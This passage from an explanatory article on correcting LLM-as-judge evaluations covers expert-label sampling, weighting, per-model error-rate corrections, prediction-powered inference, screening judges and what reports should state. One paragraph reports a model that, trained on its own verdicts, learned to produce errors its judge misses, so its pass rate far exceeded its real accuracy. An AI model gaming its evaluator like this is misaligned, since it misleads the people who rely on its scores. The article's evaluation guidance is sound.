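In their experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Larger savings are possible on tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to produce, and these probably include many of the tasks where people most want to use a judge.

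High agreement alone doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge's verdicts will be correct for 82% of the answers, and the average score will be correct, but the verdicts give no information about which answers are right.

For chat preferences, even a recent judge may only slightly reduce the number of human votes needed. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human votes in about 55,000 comparisons from Arena. If the votes and verdicts each split roughly evenly between the two answers, their squared correlation, ρ², is about 0.13, and 100 human votes combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 115 human votes alone.

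Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The example judge's ρ² falls between the two. To estimate the model's accuracy to within 3 points, an evaluator would need about 740 labels with this judge and about 1,060 without it. That could save a lot of money if each label requires a doctor or lawyer.

### Choosing the answers to check

The safest sample to check is a random one drawn from the answers under evaluation. If someone picks answers that look suspicious, the judge will probably have made more mistakes on them than usual, and the correction will be too large.

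The people who check the answers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed the verdicts, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the judge's. The developer should also finish adjusting the judge's prompt before the check, using answers outside the checked sample. Arawjo warns that changing the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes on the checked sample makes the judge look better on that sample than it is elsewhere.

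To compare two models, experts should check both models' answers to the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. On six sets of translations, Gao and colleagues found that using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% on average.

Random sampling can waste effort if the judge is usually right. To test their grader, FactForm, Feng and colleagues checked all 167 answers on which it disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges, and a random 233 of the other 831. Under inverse-probability weighting, each checked answer from the second group counts as 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6 answers, because it had a 28% chance of selection.

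Suppose the experts had found 50 grading errors in the first group and 12 in the second. The unweighted error rate would be 62 / 400 = 15.5%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many disagreements. The weighted estimate is (50 + 12 × 3.57) / 998 = 9.3%.

Checking only the disagreements would save more work but miss every mistake the graders share. Weighting can't correct for this, because an answer with no chance of selection has no valid weight. The random sample from the second group is meant to catch these mistakes, and it must be large enough to do so because each one found counts 3.6 times.

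An evaluator should also decide in advance how many labels to collect. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual interval is valid at only one sample size, chosen beforehand. Someone who recalculates it after every 20 labels and stops when one model is clearly ahead will find false differences too often. Leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose the next models to compare need special methods, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

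### Why each model needs its own correction

It is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every model. In the first worked example, Model B had a pass rate of about 0.758 and the judge's FPR on its answers was 0.60. Correcting B with the rates measured on Model A gives

(0.758 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.65,

although B is right only 45% of the time. Before the correction, B appeared to be 8 points ahead of A. Afterwards it appears to be 15 points ahead, when in reality it is 5 points behind.

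Fiedler found this with real models in the biology test where Mistral Large ranked Qwen above Gemma. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

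Using the same error rates for all models made the wrong ranking look even more certain. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the judge was so poor at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (TPR − FPR was only 0.09) that the resulting interval is useless. Prediction-powered inference ranked the right model first but overestimated its lead.

Testing whether the judge's rates differ between models is not enough to guard against a misleading correction. In mathematics, Fiedler found no significant difference in TPR − FPR, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the models were practically equal.

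Rogan–Gladen can still use old labels when the model's accuracy has changed, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR have not. Suppose the model from the 5,000-answer example gets an easier set of questions and is right 80% of the time, while the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. The judge will accept about 86% of the answers, and Rogan–Gladen will correct this to 80%. Subtracting the old average error of 18 points would give 68%. But a judge's error rates often change with the difficulty of the questions, so it is better to check some of the new answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a method that allows the error rates to vary between groups of answers.

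Further training can make an old correction useless, because the model may learn to produce the errors that the judge misses. Before Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts, it accepted 65% of wrong answers and about 96% of correct ones as a judge. After training, the pass rate was 93.8%, but the model's actual accuracy was 20%. With the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate accuracy at about 93%, and subtracting the old average error would give about 43%. A developer therefore needs new labels after each round of training and after any change to the judge or its prompt.

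### Screening judges when nobody has checked anything

Some developers have no labels when they choose a judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, an October 2026 study by DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, proposes a series of checks for this situation. The researchers tested the checks on small models that coach dental hygiene students. Five LLM judges scored the models' feedback on seven measures.

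The checks look for missing or constant scores, compare the judges with each other, and test whether any judge favours its own family of models and whether the choice of coaching model depends on the judge. They found that some of one model's answers had been cut short, which partly explained its lower scores, and that one judge reported hallucinations that no other judge did. These checks are cheap, so it makes sense to run them before paying any experts.

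Comparing five judges' scores can't show that any of them is accurate, because judges often share mistakes. If all five accept the same wrong answers, we can't detect the error from their scores.

The study's rule for keeping a judge is also lenient. A local judge passes on a measure if its agreement with the commercial judges does not differ significantly from their agreement with each other. With a small enough sample, almost any judge would pass. DeShong and colleagues say that failing to find a difference doesn't show that the judges are equivalent.

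Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training scenarios and the model feedback, and no dental expert checked them. If that material contained a mistake about gum disease, the coaching model could repeat it and all five judges could accept it. In the final stage of the proposal, experts would grade answers without seeing the judges' scores, but nobody has done this yet. Until then, the results can help rule out bad judges but can't establish that any judge is good.

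### What a report should state

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for reporting judge-based results. Combined with the problems above, they suggest that a report should give:

- the raw pass rate and the corrected accuracy, with the name of the correction
- the exact versions of the model and the judge, and the judge's prompt
- how many answers people checked, how they chose them, and any weights they used
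- who did the checking, how often they agreed, and whether they could see the judge's verdicts
- the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, as counts as well as percentages
- a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty from the checked sample
- for a comparison, an interval for the difference between the models, and whether they share a correction

The counts matter because opposite errors can cancel out. In the study of recommenders, the judge's overall figure was only 4 points too low because its 8 wrong acceptances offset half of its 16 wrong rejections.

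For the example with 5,000 answers, a short version could read:

The judge accepted 72% of 5,000 answers. Two experts checked another 200 randomly drawn answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 104 of the 108 right answers and 40 of the 92 wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference puts the model's accuracy at 54%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 60%. This correction applies only to this version of the model, on questions of this kind.
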